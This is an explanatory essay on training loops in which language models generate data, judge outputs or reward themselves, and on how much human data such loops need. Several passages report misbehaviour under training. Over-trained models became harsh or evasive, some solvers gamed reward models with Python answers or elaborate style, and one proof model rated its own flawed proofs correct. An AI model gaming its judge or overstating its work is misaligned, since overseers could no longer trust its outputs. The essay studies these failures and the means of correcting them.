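If a model can't create information about a target, any gain from checking its own work must come from information it already has. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "sharpening" for training that shifts a model towards the responses it rates highest among its own.

In the simplest version, the rating is just the logarithm of the probability that the model gives a response. One form of training then sets

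new probability ∝ old probability × e^(rating/β)

where a smaller β allows a larger change. With β at 1, this amounts to squaring each probability and rescaling so that they add up to 1. If a model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the new figures are 78%, 20% and 2%. If A is right, accuracy rises by 18 points. If B is right, it falls by 10. Sharpening, like voting, helps only when the model's confidence goes with being right.

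Huang, Block and colleagues had models write 50 responses to each question and picked the one with the highest overall probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat the usual method of choosing the most likely token at each step. A model can easily calculate the probability of a finished response, but finding the most probable one among all possible responses can be extremely hard. In that sense, the model's knowledge is present but hidden, and training reduces the computation needed to use it. As in the Go argument, more computation brings out what the model already contains, without violating the inequality.

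Huang, Block and colleagues prove that filtering and imitation work when the original model already produces good responses often enough. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can sometimes work without meeting this requirement, but it still relies on the model's own ratings to recognise good responses.

### Does the outside source have to be a person?

A self-improving system can be fully automatic and still receive outside information, though discussions of self-improvement often treat "no humans" and "no outside information" as the same condition. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a process that runs without continuous human supervision, but allows it to use separate verifiers, reward models and even teacher models. Because these can bring in outside information, the data processing inequality doesn't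 limit such a system to the information it had at the start.

Zenil and colleagues explicitly distinguish human labour from new information. An automated laboratory that reads its own instruments, runs experiments and submits its conclusions to independent checks might need very little human labour yet constantly receive new information. A proof checker or a failed experiment can correct a model just as a person can, and human text adds little if it only repeats information the model already has.

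Open-ended improvement seems to pose a harder problem. A Go program can use the same definition of winning forever, but a system that keeps moving into new fields will sometimes need new tests as well as new answers. If it also designs those tests and judges the results, its scores may show only that its answers increasingly match its own judgments, so it still needs a check outside its control that can prove it wrong.

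According to the theory, then, the loop needs a source of information or checking outside the model, but that source doesn't have to be a person. The kind of source depends on what the model is meant to learn. Laboratory instruments can record whether a new drug causes bleeding. But if the model is meant to learn whether the woman with the sore knee would prefer a cautious answer or a quick one, the information has to start with her, even if she never ranks or labels a reply.

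## How much does a small share of human data add?

Zenil and colleagues found that a 1% share of true data could keep a training loop from drifting, but their result holds only in an idealised model. Experiments are needed to measure how much a small amount of human data adds in real training.

In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) gradually replaced the human examples in a training set with synthetic ones, keeping the size of the set fixed. They used four datasets for fact verification, where a model decides whether a passage supports a claim, and four for question answering, where it answers a question about a passage. GPT-3.5 wrote one synthetic example for every human one, based on the same passage. Ashok and May then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each mixture and tested it on examples from the original datasets.

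On almost every dataset, performance fell only slightly until 90% of the examples were synthetic, then dropped sharply. The table shows the question-answering results as BLEU scores, which measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, with 100 for a perfect match.

| Dataset | All human | 90% synthetic | All synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, conversational questions | 47.9 | 44.5 | 18.2 |
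| FairytaleQA, children's stories | 39.3 | 38.1 | 30.1 |
| QAConv, emails and discussions | 35.1 | 34.8 | 30.2 |
| ROPES, applying a passage to a new situation | 67.0 | 71.0 | 62.1 |

Ashok and May then compared 5,000 purely synthetic training examples with a mixture of the same size that included 125 human examples, or 2.5%. The mixture scored higher in all 12 question-answering comparisons, three on each dataset. On average, the human examples raised the ROPES score from 59.6 to 69.5, but the QAConv score only from 35.2 to 37.4. Using 250 human examples brought no consistent further gain.

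The human examples probably helped in part by teaching the model what form an answer should take. GPT-3.5 tended to write longer answers than people did, and a model that learns this habit scores lower when the reference answer is short. On CoQA, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 36.2% to 13.6% when the last human examples were removed. But Ashok and May also measured how often the model's answer contained the reference, or the reverse. In one direction that share stayed at 58.2%, as expected if the model had begun adding extra words around correct answers. On ROPES the same measure fell by more than ten points, so form can't explain everything.

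A small share of human data no longer had an outsized effect when the training and test examples came from different datasets. A model trained on two fact-verification datasets scored 83.0% on a third, FEVER, when its training data was all human and 76.0% when it was all synthetic, and its score fell fairly steadily as the synthetic share rose. A small human sample seems to help mainly by showing the model how the people behind a particular dataset ask questions and what they accept as an answer. Diplodocus similarly needed human games to learn its opponents' conventions.

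### What 200 human examples are worth

To put a price on human examples, Ashok and May fitted a curve to the scores of models trained only on synthetic data:

score = a + b · ln(number of examples)

They then added 200 human examples and used the curve to work out how much more synthetic data would have given the same score. On this curve, every doubling of the data adds the same amount to the score. If each doubling adds one point, matching a three-point gain when starting from 3,000 examples takes three doublings, or 21,000 more synthetic examples.

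The median estimate was 237 extra synthetic examples for FEVER, 6,006 for ROPES, 16,905 for WANLI (another fact-verification dataset), and 36,901 for FairytaleQA. On WANLI, a human example is worth buying if it costs less than about 85 times as much as a synthetic one. On FEVER, where scores had already levelled off, it is worth buying only if the two cost about the same. The larger figures depend on extending the curve a long way, and Ashok and May advise against taking the most extreme ones literally.

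Even the purely synthetic data relied on people, who had written most of the passages. The prompts for GPT-3.5 also included three examples from the original training set. Without instructions on which kind of claim to write, GPT-3.5 wrote true ones about 90% of the time, compared with 33% to 60% in the original datasets, so the researchers had to specify the kind. The human data was also partly synthetic, since GPT-3 drafted the examples in WANLI before crowd workers revised and labelled them.

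Synthetic data from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all produced the same pattern, so it wasn't peculiar to one weak model, but these models are now old and the threshold could differ for a model from 2026. Researchers have also changed how they use machine-written data. Ashok and May trained models to imitate finished examples, while R-Zero and similar systems use reinforcement learning on questions they generate themselves. For these systems, a little human data might raise the peak or postpone the decline.

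### Adding anchors to R-Zero

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*. Their method, R-Few, adds a small set of human examples to R-Zero's method. The examples came from WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. One version used 1% of the collection, about 2,320 items, and another used 5%, about 11,600. R-Few is probably the closest test yet of Sutskever's proportions.

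Before the proposer writes a question, it sees between zero and five anchors, chosen at random. With none, it can explore as freely as R-Zero does, and with a few, it has examples of sensible questions. The solver then attempts each new question and each anchor eight times. It trains on those of middling difficulty, where 30% to 70% of its attempts match the known answer or the pseudo-label. The anchors get extra weight so that the solver doesn't forget them.

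| Training of Qwen3-8B | Items from WebInstruct | Average on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | 2,320 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | 11,600 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, trained on the full set | 232,000 | 56.0 |

With the first 2,320 anchors, R-Few gained 1.4 points over R-Zero, or 0.60 points per thousand anchors. The next 9,280 added 1.6 points, or 0.17 per thousand. General-Reasoner gained 6.1 points over the base model from the full set, or 0.03 per thousand. (The paper's abstract describes the larger R-Few gain, 3.0 points over R-Zero, as a gain on mathematics. By the paper's own table, it is 3.4 points on the five maths benchmarks and 3.0 on all nine.)

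On a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, 5% of WebInstruct was no substitute for all of it. R-Few scored 50.7 and General-Reasoner 54.3.

The gains per thousand probably overstate the anchors' effect, because R-Few also differs from R-Zero in other ways. It has a warm-up that teaches the proposer to follow its instructions, and it selects questions of medium difficulty during training. When Yu, Liang and colleagues removed either feature from the 5% version, the average fell by about 1.5 points, or half of R-Few's lead over R-Zero. None of their three ablations removes only the anchors.

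Chance could also account for some of the 1.4-point gain from 1%. Half of that gain comes from AMC, a set of competition problems on which R-Few scored 69.3 and R-Zero 62.8. But *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 70.0 on AMC for R-Zero with the same base model, although R-Zero's nine-benchmark average there was again 53.7.

R-Few's 1% is a share of WebInstruct, not of the data R-Few trained on, so it isn't quite Sutskever's 1% either. The solver trained for 100 steps with a batch size of 512. If each batch held 512 questions, it trained on 51,200 in total, and using every anchor once would make the human share 4.5% in the smaller version and 23% in the larger one. The true shares depend on how many anchors passed the difficulty filter and how often the solver reused them.

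The anchors' effect on the questions is easier to see. In R-Zero, a measure of variety based on pairs of neighbouring words fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It then recovered, but mainly because the questions had become extremely long, and longer texts contain more different word pairs. R-Few's questions got harder while their length and variety stayed stable. R-Few's scores also levelled off later than R-Zero's. Yu, Liang and colleagues describe this as a delay, so the anchors may postpone the limit without removing it.

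### Does the outside text have to come from people?

R-Few's anchors are human data only in a loose sense. They came from existing web pages, so nobody wrote them to teach this model or picked them to fill gaps in its knowledge. If such text works this well, a training loop might not need ready-made questions.

SPICE, developed at Meta, tests this with 20,000 documents, some about mathematics and some on general subjects. The same model acts as proposer and solver. The proposer reads a passage, writes a question and takes the answer from the text. The solver has to answer without seeing the passage. The answer key therefore doesn't depend on a vote among the solver's own attempts, though the proposer can still misread the passage or write a question that its answer doesn't fit.

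The proposer's reward for a valid question is

reward = e^(−(v − 0.25)² / 0.02), where v = p(1 − p)

and p is the share of the solver's eight attempts that are correct. The reward is 1 if four attempts succeed, 0.82 if two do, 0.37 if only one does, and 0.04 if none do. An invalid question costs the proposer 0.1.

One passage gave the sizes of the Sun and Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the proposer generated a question about the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. Much later, it generated a question from the same passage about an imaginary planet with a moon the size of ours and a star the size of the Sun. Given the distance to this moon, the solver had to find how far away the star must be for the moon to cover it exactly. This required working out a ratio, but the correct option was still a figure from the passage.

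SPICE averaged 55.4 on the nine benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, which places it between the two versions of R-Few. It scored 51.4 with the 4-billion-parameter model, slightly ahead of both. Yu, Liang and colleagues took these scores from the SPICE paper instead of rerunning the system, so differences of a point or so mean little. But documents without questions seem to help about as much as thousands of ready-made questions with answers.

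Liu, Jin and colleagues also ran their system on the smaller model without the documents. The model averaged 40.7 on a slightly larger set of benchmarks, against 43.9 with documents and 35.8 for the base model, so the documents accounted for about 40% of the improvement. They could have helped by keeping the answers accurate and the questions varied. They may not have taught the model many new facts, since Qwen3 could have seen some of the same web pages in pretraining.

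The choice of text also determined what the model got better at. SPICE averaged 53.4 on maths and 29.8 on general reasoning when it used only mathematical documents, compared with 44.4 and 37.0 when it used only general ones. In R-Few, anchors from one subject also tended to help most in that subject, though maths anchors were useful more widely. A developer can therefore use a small amount of outside text to influence which skills a loop improves, as well as to stabilise it.

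SPICE shows that this text doesn't need to be written with AI training in mind. People presumably wrote most of the documents, though, so it doesn't show that a machine could have written them. A cleaner test would replace R-Few's anchors with the same number of questions from a stronger, unrelated model. R-Quest's success with GPT-5.6 Sol's labels comes fairly close to that test. The benefit probably comes from text that is accurate, varied and independent of the model's own mistakes. People have written plenty of such text, but these experiments give little reason to think it can only come from them.

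### Which items should people label?

R-Few chose its anchors at random. A developer with a limited budget for human labels might do better to choose the items deliberately, and research teams have succeeded with opposite choices.

In *Easy Samples Are All You Need*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used labels only for easy problems, arguing that answers to hard ones cost much more to obtain. Their system, EasyRL, had 20,000 maths problems but answers to only 2,000 of the easier ones. The model first trained on these 2,000, then attempted each of the 18,000 harder problems twice. If its two answers agreed, it used them as a pseudo-label. It reconsidered some of the remaining problems and left the most uncertain for a later round, when it would be more capable. The table shows average scores on five maths tests after three rounds.

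| Training data | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 32.6 | 38.5 |
| 2,000 easy problems with answers | 35.7 | 43.3 |
| The same, plus 18,000 harder ones without answers (EasyRL) | 40.3 | 50.6 |
| All 20,000 with answers | 39.5 | 49.5 |

EasyRL matched full labelling with a tenth of the labels. Its slightly higher score means little, because one of the tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, and one more correct answer there adds 0.7 points to the average. The comparison shows that easy labels can be enough, but not that they are better than the same number of hard ones. All the labels came from an existing dataset, and the researchers tested the method only on questions with checkable answers.

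For preferences, a label is most valuable where an AI judge is likely to be wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, designed a system that looks for such cases. GPT-4o first chooses the better reply in every pair, and a reward model trains on its choices. The system then calculates a margin for each pair:

margin = score of the reply GPT-4o preferred − score of the other reply

Suppose GPT-4o rated a reply telling the woman on warfarin that ibuprofen is fine above one that sent her to her doctor. If it chose the more cautious reply in most similar pairs, the reward model will have learned to score caution higher, and the margin for this pair will be negative. When a margin is strongly negative, the system treats GPT-4o's label as wrong and reverses it automatically. People start by labelling the pairs just above that cut-off, where the reward model is less sure. Pairs with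 large positive margins keep GPT-4o's label. The reward model then trains again on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the AI labels that look most reliable.

The researchers tested this on two sets of human preferences, one with 161,000 comparisons of chatbot replies and the other with 93,000 comparisons of Reddit post summaries. With human labels for 6% of the chatbot data, the reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. Labelling the same number of randomly chosen pairs produced less than a tenth of that gain. With human labels for 7% of the summary data, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. In a related test that started from a weaker AI judge, accuracy rose only from 75.0% to 75.7% over five rounds without human labels, but reached 87.7% with them.

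Chatbots trained on the resulting labels did slightly better than those trained on human labels for every pair. On the chatbot data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as judge, chose their replies over a baseline model's 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for the chatbots trained on full human labelling.

The figures of 6% and 7% leave out a lot of human work. The system looked up existing labels instead of collecting new ones. Xu and colleagues had first trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed those that differed from its predictions, which were 25% of the chatbot data and 20% of the summaries. The system received these corrected labels as its "human" judgements and was also measured against them. A reward model can probably match labels corrected by another reward model more easily than it can match people's own labels, because people often disagree, as InstructGPT's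 labellers did.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) directed human effort in a similar way on a much larger scale. They collected 40 million pairs of replies from public sources and trained reward models on the 26 million that passed their checks. People first judged a small set of pairs. They could use search engines and AI tools but had to make the final decision themselves. Over eight rounds, the system then tested the current reward model on these pairs and retrieved similar unverified ones. It retrieved up to eight for each pair the model got wrong. For a correct prediction made with probability p, it retrieved 8(1 − p), rounded up, which is four if p is 0.6 and one if p is 0.9. A group of language models labelled the new pairs, guided by the most similar human-labelled examples.

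This stage produced about a million pairs, and the rest of the process ran without people. People therefore labelled at most about 4% of the 26 million pairs, and possibly far less, because models labelled many of the first million. The version built on Qwen3-8B averaged 79.3 on seven tests of reward models, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model in the comparison, which had 70 billion parameters.

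The researchers trained the main reward model on the AI labels during those eight rounds, and never used most of the human labels to train it. They used the human labels to choose its best version, find its errors, and give the AI judges examples to follow. They then used a second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, to help decide which of the remaining millions of pairs to keep. Different human judgements could therefore have changed much of the final dataset, even though people labelled little of it.

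## Can AI judges replace human judges where no program can check the answer?

A program can't grade advice, essays or long proofs in ordinary language by matching them to an answer key. Two good replies to the woman taking warfarin may share hardly any words, and a proof can reach a true conclusion through a step that doesn't follow. A person or a model has to judge such work, and the judgements become the training signal. Developers already train reward models on a few human judgements and use them to score many outputs. They have also tried to replace those human judgements by giving a model written instructions and having it compare the outputs itself.

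### Sixteen principles instead of labels

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the best-known version of this idea, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., December 2022). The researchers trained a chatbot to be harmless without any human labels marking outputs as harmful. They wrote 16 short principles, called a constitution, and had models apply them in two stages.

The first stage starts with a chatbot that human feedback has already trained to be helpful, but not to be harmless:

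1. The chatbot gets a request meant to provoke a harmful reply. In one example, a user wants to break into a neighbour's wifi, and the chatbot recommends an app for it.
2. A written instruction asks the chatbot what is harmful about its reply. It answers that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. A second instruction asks for a rewrite, and the chatbot now advises against the plan.
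4. The chatbot repeats the criticism and rewriting until it has made four revisions, each guided by a principle drawn at random.
5. A freshly pretrained model learns to imitate the revisions, along with ordinary helpful replies.

The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original responses. Large models did almost as well when they revised without writing a criticism first.

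In the second stage, the new model writes two replies to each provocative request, and a judge model chooses between them. Under one of the principles, the judge picks the reply that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The judge's confidence becomes the label, so if it gives one reply a 70% probability of being better, that reply's label is 0.7 rather than 1. A reward model learns from these labels, and reinforcement learning then proceeds much as it did for InstructGPT.

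The judge used the principles to make all the harmlessness comparisons, 182,831 of them, so none of those labels came from people. But people made the 135,296 helpfulness comparisons, about 43% of the total used to train the reward model. They also wrote 42,496 of the provocative requests.

Crowdworkers then talked to the finished models and compared their replies. They rated the model trained with AI feedback as more harmless than the models trained only with human feedback, and almost as helpful. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the older human labels were collected under a different standard from the one used in the test. The workers who produced those labels had simply chosen the more harmless reply, which was often a refusal to discuss the subject. In the new test, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer replies that gave reasons for any objection.

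That mismatch is also an argument for the method, because updating the human labels would have meant collecting tens of thousands of new ones, while a researcher can change a principle by rewriting a sentence. But each of the 16 principles guided an average of more than 11,000 of the judge's comparisons, and the researchers say they chose them in a fairly ad hoc way. They thought a wider group should redevelop the principles in future.

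Anthropic has since given its constitution a larger role. The January 2026 version relies more on reasoning from principles than on rigid rules, though it keeps some absolute bans, such as one on helping with bioweapons (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*). According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the document to write several kinds of training data, including material that teaches the constitution itself, conversations where it might apply, replies in line with its values, and rankings of possible replies. Future versions of Claude can then train on this data, so each model can help train later ones, with the constitution as a common reference.

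### How AI feedback compares with human feedback

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, ran a more direct comparison at Google. They had a large model, PaLM 2 L, label pairs of replies that people had already labelled. They then trained one small model with the human labels and another with the AI labels. Human raters compared each model's replies with those of a baseline, the small model before reinforcement learning.

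| Human raters' verdict | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts preferred to the baseline's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the baseline's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies rated harmless (baseline 64%) | 88% | 76% |

When raters compared the two trained models, they chose the one trained with AI feedback 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split. The AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Combining both kinds of label brought no improvement over human labels alone, which would be expected if the AI labels mostly duplicated the information in the human ones.

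A model as small as the one in training could also do the judging. With the small version of PaLM 2 as judge, raters preferred the trained model's summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time. Lee and colleagues then dropped the reward model and had the small judge score each output from 1 to 10 during training:

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

where P(7), for example, is the probability that the judge gives to a 7. A judge that puts 50% on 7, 30% on 8 and 20% on 9 therefore gives 7.7. Raters preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time and the helpful replies 66% of the time. For the helpful replies, the judge and the model in training had started out as exactly the same model. Direct scoring also avoids the problem that Christiano and colleagues met in Pong, where a reward model trained on early behaviour became less reliable as the agent changed.

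These were small models from 2023, and raters could assess the tasks by reading a few paragraphs. If the AI judge and the raters both missed a factual error, it wouldn't show up in the win rates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field, still cites this study for the claim that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue. The review adds that AI feedback inherits many of the problems of human feedback, and describes newer work that uses a few reliable human labels to correct many biased AI ones.

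Xu and colleagues' 2025 experiment looks less favourable to AI judges, since adding a small share of corrected human labels to GPT-4o's labels made their reward model much more accurate. The two results are compatible, because Lee's team measured how much people liked the finished model, while Xu's team measured agreement on individual pairs. A judge can disagree with people about many pairs and still, on average, move a model toward answers they like.

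### Training hard against an imperfect judge

Small errors in a judge matter more as training goes on. Suppose a judge adds a point for every caution in a reply about warfarin. The woman needs the first one, to ask her doctor, and benefits a little from the second, about signs of bleeding. After that, more cautions only bury the answer. On an invented scale, the result might look like this:

| Cautions in the reply | Judge's score | Usefulness to her |
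|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

At first, training for a higher score makes the replies better. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the replies become less useful, so a developer who watches only the score would think the replies were still improving.

Something like this happened to the models trained with the constitution. When trained too long, they became too harsh with people who made provocative requests, or told most of them "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues call this Goodharting, after the rule that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target, and cite a 2022 study of the problem by Gao and colleagues. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

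Even when people had supplied the labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, crowdworkers' ratings of the model's harmlessness declined late in training. The researchers suspect this was because the model was becoming more evasive, which the older labels had rewarded.

AI judges also have biases. Lee and colleagues found that the order of two replies could affect which one the judge preferred, especially with smaller judges, so they asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the answers. A bias toward elaborate replies is harder to cancel out. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) tested one of the Skywork-Reward-V2 models on pairs with a known better reply. It chose correctly 97.4% of the time when the better reply was also the more elaborate one, but only 85.1% when it was plainer. A model in training could therefore earn higher scores by making its replies more elaborate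 without making them better.

Models can also be lenient towards their own work. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had a model write a proof and assess it in one go. The model tended to claim that the proof was correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. This overconfidence isn't quite the same as preferring its own writing to someone else's, but either would be a problem for a model that supplies its own reward.

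### Models that reward themselves

In self-rewarding training, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, one model writes several replies to a request, scores them, and learns to prefer the highest-scoring reply to the lowest-scoring one. The requests are developed from an initial collection that comes from outside the model. Chu and colleagues accept that the method can work but warn that it may reinforce the model's biases as a judge, since nothing in the process corrects its scores.

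*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) also removes the need to collect requests. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters both writes the requests and answers them, and it is rewarded more for requests whose answers score badly. The scores come from a fixed Skywork reward model, so they still depend on the human judgements used to train it.

With an earlier reward model, from the OpenAssistant project, the solver sometimes learned to answer most requests in Python, whatever the user had asked. Higher scores from that reward model also failed to bring better results on AlpacaEval, a standard test of replies to general requests. Kuba and colleagues therefore added a quality score, Q, of up to seven points from a frozen copy of the original model:

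solver's reward = judge's score + Q

proposer's reward = average Q − average judge's score

The proposer now does best with requests that are hard for the solver but still clear and answerable. With this addition, the researchers found that training could continue "effectively, indefinitely". They trained in one continuous run, without separate rounds, and their published examples go up to 1,500 iterations.

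GPT-4o graded the models' answers on AlpacaEval, with ties counted separately. The self-play model beat the original 40.6% of the time. The original would beat itself a third of the time. A model trained by reinforcement learning on an existing set of requests beat the original 40.9% of the time. Further training with self-play raised that model's win rate to 43.1%, but the rate fell to 40.0% when the self-play training left out the quality score.

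The seven criteria behind the quality score cover qualities such as clarity, completeness and whether the user will like the style, but none measures whether the reply is true. After 1,000 iterations, the proposer generated a request for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using a 12-litre scuba tank. The solver's reply expressed doubt that this was possible, then offered a design that gave the pressure at that depth as about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level, when it is actually about 11 times.

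### Retraining the judge

Since a fixed judge can teach only the distinctions it already makes, Chu and colleagues retrain theirs in every round. J-Zero has a proposer, a solver and a separate judge. The proposer learns to write requests on which the solver scores badly, mostly for things like emails, explanations and advice, and the solver then trains on those where its replies vary most in score. Finally, the judge trains on pairs of replies whose order follows from how the system made them:

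- The solver's reply counts as better than the proposer's reply to the same request, because only the solver has trained to answer.
- A reply built up in parts counts as better than the solver's direct reply. The proposer divides the request into three to five smaller tasks, the solver does each one, and the proposer combines the results.

Neither kind of label depends on the judge's own scores, so the judge can't simply confirm its own mistakes, but the labels can still be wrong. To check them, Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 choose the better reply in each pair. In the first round, its choices matched 87.9% of the labels of the first kind but only 21.1% of the second, because the solver was still too weak to do the smaller tasks well. The judge trained on equal numbers of each, so only about 55% of its first-round labels matched Opus's choices. In later rounds, agreement was around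 66% for the first kind and 70% to 80% for the second.

J-Zero ran for ten rounds and was still improving when it stopped. The table shows average scores for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters.

| Training | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero, at its best | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a fixed judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero with a retrained judge | 54.4 | 20.8 |

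The version with a fixed judge kept up for three rounds and then levelled off. Retraining also made the judge less susceptible to style. Its accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9% on pairs where the better reply was plainer, but fell slightly, from 97.4% to 96.7%, on pairs where the better reply was more elaborate.

The open-ended scores deserve some caution. Two other AI models, rather than people, graded the answers, and they may share the judge's biases. AlpacaEval alone accounts for two thirds of the improvement. With a Llama model in place of Qwen3, the open-ended average rose only from 17.0 to 17.3. The gains on checkable tasks are more convincing, because a shared bias toward polished writing can't make a wrong answer count as correct.

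The ten rounds also add up to only 150 training steps for the solver, at 15 per round, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. The "zero data" in the paper's title refers only to the loop, because the judge began as a Skywork reward model, which people had helped to train. J-Zero therefore tests whether a judge can keep improving without new human preferences, but doesn't show whether one could start without any.

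### Rubrics

Another way to constrain a judge is to give it a rubric, a list of criteria that often have points attached. AI feedback began as a replacement for people's preference labels and now includes rubric-based rewards, which extend reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers, according to a 2025 book also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For the warfarin question, a pharmacist might give 4 points for telling the woman not to take ibuprofen before asking her doctor, 3 for explaining the risk of bleeding, 2 for suggesting paracetamol, and 1 for keeping the reply short. A reply that meets only the first and third criteria scores 6 out of 10.

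Applying this rubric is easier for a model than judging how good a reply is overall, and a reply gains no points for extra cautions. But a rubric covers only what its author thought of. A reply could meet all four criteria, add a dangerous mistake about her warfarin dose, and still score 10. Kuba's seven criteria, for example, leave out something as basic as truth.

### How DeepSeek handed proof-marking over to models

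In November 2025, Shao and colleagues took up proofs, which DeepSeek had left out of R1's training, using rubrics, expert scores and retrained judges. They collected 17,503 competition problems from the web and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these proofs by a rubric that gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw.

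A verifier learned to list the faults in a proof and give it a score:

verifier's reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

If the expert gave 0.5 and the verifier gives 1, the reward is 0.5. This formula has a loophole: a verifier that correctly gives a bad proof 0 gets the full reward even if it invented the faults. So the experts also scored a set of the verifier's analyses, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to do the same. The verifier's reward was multiplied by the meta-verifier's score, so a correct score justified by invented faults was no longer rewarded. The average quality of the analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. Because the meta-verifier also helped set the reward, some of the rise could come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier scores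 highly, rather than better ones.

The verifier then became the judge for a model that writes proofs. That model also had to assess its own work:

reward = 0.76 × proof's score + 0.24 × score for the self-assessment

| Proof | Model's own verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1 |
| Correct | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed, with the real faults listed | 0.24 |
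| Fatally flawed | Correct | 0 |

A model that can't find a proof therefore does better by admitting it, which discourages the overconfidence the researchers had seen earlier.

As the proofs improved, their mistakes became subtler and took experts longer to find. DeepSeek first had the verifier analyse each proof several times, so experts only had to review the faults it reported. DeepSeek then automated that review too. If an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks several times whether the fault is real, and the majority of those checks decides. A proof gets the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses support, or 1 if no analysis finds a real fault. The system discards unclear cases or sends them to an expert.

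Running a verifier repeatedly helps because one that detects a particular flaw 20% of the time will detect it at least once in 16 independent attempts about 97% of the time. More attempts make no difference if the verifier never detects that kind of flaw.

In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced the experts' labels entirely. Shao and colleagues report that quality checks showed good agreement with expert judgement, though they don't give a rate. The competition results are stronger evidence, because experts marked the final proofs. The model fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. To get these results, it started with a pool of 64 proofs per problem, checked each proof 64 times, and refined them for up to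 16 rounds. The proofs that solved a problem completely had passed all 64 checks, so the automatic judge evidently still largely agreed with the experts on problems of this kind.

Grading still depended on the experts' early marks in the rounds where they labelled nothing. The verifier had learned from those marks to tell a minor gap from a fatal one, and the meta-verifier had learned which criticisms are fair. Under the experts' rubric, a proof that relies on a published result without proving it can't get full marks. That suits an exam, but research mathematicians routinely cite one another's theorems, and a verifier trained this way would mark down their proofs until somebody changed the rubric.

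Mathematicians mostly agree on whether a step in a proof follows, so a limited number of expert marks is enough to set a standard. People agree less about what makes advice good. InstructGPT's labellers often disagreed, and a haematologist and a patient with a sore knee might disagree about when medical advice is too cautious. A verifier trained on the haematologist's marks would apply the haematologist's standard to millions of replies, no matter how many patients would have marked them differently.

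## Can people add anything once models know more than they do?

DeepSeek's experts could set a standard for proofs because they could still tell a sound proof from a flawed one. Some questions are too large for anyone to judge the answer that way. For example, a hospital might ask a model whether to move all its warfarin patients to a newer drug. A good answer depends on many trials, the patients' records and the budget, and one doctor could hardly read enough to tell whether the model's recommendation was right.

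Paul Christiano's proposal for such questions, iterated amplification, uses the same structure as AlphaGo Zero, whose network learned to imitate its own slower search. His essay *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) suggests training a question-answering model the same way. Using the model many times on parts of a problem should give a better answer than using it once, and the model can then learn to give the better answer directly.

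### One round of amplification

In the version that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) set out in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, a person directs the copies of the model. For the hospital's question, one round would go like this:

1. A doctor divides the question into smaller ones, such as how many strokes and serious bleeds occur with each drug, which patients can't take the new one, and what the change would cost.
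2. Copies of the model answer these questions.
3. The doctor combines the answers into a recommendation. She has to decide, for example, how many extra bleeds would be too high a price for preventing one stroke.
4. A second model learns from records of her work to predict which questions she would ask and how she would combine the answers.
5. This imitator takes her place and works through many more problems with copies of the main model.
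6. The main model learns to give the resulting answers directly, without the intermediate questions.

The doctor then starts the next round with better assistants. At first, the model's answers are random, so it can only learn the simple answers she gives on her own. Once it has learned those, she can use it for questions one step harder, and so on.

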